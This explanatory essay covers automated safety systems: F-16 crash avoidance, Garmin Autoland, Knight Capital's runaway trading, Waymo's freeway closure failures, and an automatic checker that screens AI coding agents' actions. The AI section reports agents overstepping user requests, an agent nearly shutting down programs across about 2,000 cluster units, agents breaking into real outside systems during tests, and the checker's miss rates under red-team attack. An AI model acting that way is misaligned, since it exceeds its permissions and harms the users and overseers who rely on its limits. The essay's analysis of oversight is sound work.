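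An aircraft can't stop in midair to avoid a crash, so the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the ground. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. It waits until almost the last moment to avoid interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. The system does not land the aircraft, so a pilot who loses consciousness must regain it to do so.

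Once activated, Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), it was first used outside testing on 20 December 2025, after a small aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The system took over automatically and announced on the radio that the pilot was incapacitated.

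That announcement was wrong. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. The operator told AIN that the pilots left the system on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The flight shows that the system can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but the two pilots supervised it throughout, and controllers on the ground had to keep other aircraft out of the way.

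### Knight Capital

Human supervision can't replace automatic limits when a system acts very quickly. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

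A technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The eighth server still held code the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 and never retested the old code. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders that it had already filled. It generated more than 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders.

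Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up when the market opened. Their screen did not show the firm's limits, and it lagged in heavy trading. It also could not stop orders, because it was not connected to the software that placed them. Before the opening, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the underlying error, but nobody had designed these as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

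While the system was still trading, the staff misdiagnosed the problem under pressure, and their attempted repair made it worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the old code began to run there too.

Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At that rate, a control that blocked further orders once the account reached its limit would have acted within a second, while a supervisor who needed one minute to notice, understand and stop the trading would have let through nearly $150 million in positions.

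The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the server with those coming in. Another part of the firm's system had the information that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass it on. An automatic limit can cost money by mistakenly halting legitimate trading, but one of Knight's trading groups already used automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies.

### Robotaxis and the closed freeway

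A robotaxi faces more varied situations than a metro train and has to reach a safe state among other traffic. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, based on about 50 million miles driven up to 2024.

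This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary streets. The evidence is much weaker for freeways, because Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude them. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the software keeps changing, so a car on the road today may behave differently from the ones that drove many of those miles.

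NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists 13 cases in April and May in which Waymo cars entered closed areas at freeway roadworks. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Some cars had not recognised the roadworks, and some had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software on all 3,871 affected systems by the end of June.

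On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

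Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as calling the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the recent incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states. But three harmless entries are weak evidence of safety. If one entry in three led to a collision, all three would still end safely about 30% of the time.

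The repeated failure is compatible with the good injury record because active closures make up a tiny share of the miles driven. Misreading a row of cones also matters more in a fleet than with a human driver, because every car with the same software may make the same mistake. Remote assistants could not be relied on to prevent it, since a car that has not recognised a closure would not request help with it.

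Banning the cars from freeways makes passengers less safe if they switch to human drivers who crash more often. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't be used to estimate the added risk. The ban still seems reasonable, because the road workers behind the cones did not agree to be put at risk and the cars had repeated the error after a fix. California will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Later in November, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

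Automated cars can also recognise a hazard without responding adequately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers an earlier recall, states that a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop.

### AI agents that work for hours

An AI agent left running overnight can take thousands of actions before its user looks again. The automatic check in Claude Code, which caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, is meant to make this safer. An AI model examines actions before they run and blocks those that seem risky or go beyond what the user asked for. Actions that only read information skip the check, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can usually reverse.

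Anthropic built the check in two stages. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reviews only what the first flagged. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't affect its decision. This removes one way for the agent and the check to fail together, but there may be others, since both are language models from the same company.

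In its first published tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to tidy up some work does not give permission to overwrite its history.

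Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks, and Anthropic reports that later changes reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would be likely to do by itself, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic also reports that the check stopped one of the company's own agents from shutting down programs across about 2,000 units of a computer cluster.

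Even a modest miss rate matters over a long run. If an agent oversteps ten times and the check has an independent 17% chance of missing each overstep, the chance that at least one gets through is 84%. Most oversteps may do little harm, but a single deletion in the wrong place could do serious damage.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must go back to asking the user for approval. If it is running in a mode where it cannot ask, the program ends. This stops an agent from trying one forbidden route after another. False alarms also count towards the total, so at the measured rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. If the user were asleep, the agent would wait and some working time would be lost, whereas a diabetic's glucose keeps falling if nobody answers the alarm.

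Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes themselves fits this evidence if they read the proposed change carefully. Someone who approves a change without reading it would probably do worse than the automated check.

Limits on what an agent can reach matter as much as judgements about each action. In 2026, agents from several AI companies got into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The public learned the details from later investigations. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings about a July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September, and in October the UK AI Security Institute published an analysis of a test it had run in July.

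These dates show when the findings became public, and staff may have noticed something earlier. Either way, an investigation can't protect a system that agents have already entered. In Anthropic's four cases, the models were told the tests were simulations, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. An automatic check before each run might have revealed that the barrier meant to contain their mistakes was missing.

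### When stopping is not enough

Stopping an agent prevents its next action but does not reverse the earlier ones. The agent may have sent emails, paid a supplier or published a file, and other people may already have acted on the emails or copied the file. Knight Capital similarly still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after its orders stopped.

Stopping an automated system halfway through a job can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If a safety check stops the agent partway, each database will hold only some of the records, and a program that searches just one will miss the rest. Servers the agent has rented will keep running up charges, and tasks it has scheduled will still start.

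People can create a safe state in advance for much of this work. The company can keep the old database until somebody has checked the new one, so that stopping at any point leaves a complete copy. It can set rented servers to expire and hold outgoing emails for an hour before sending them. Each of these steps gives people more time to notice a mistake. None of them can undo the leak of a password that strangers have already copied, so the surest protection there is to give the agent no access to the password.
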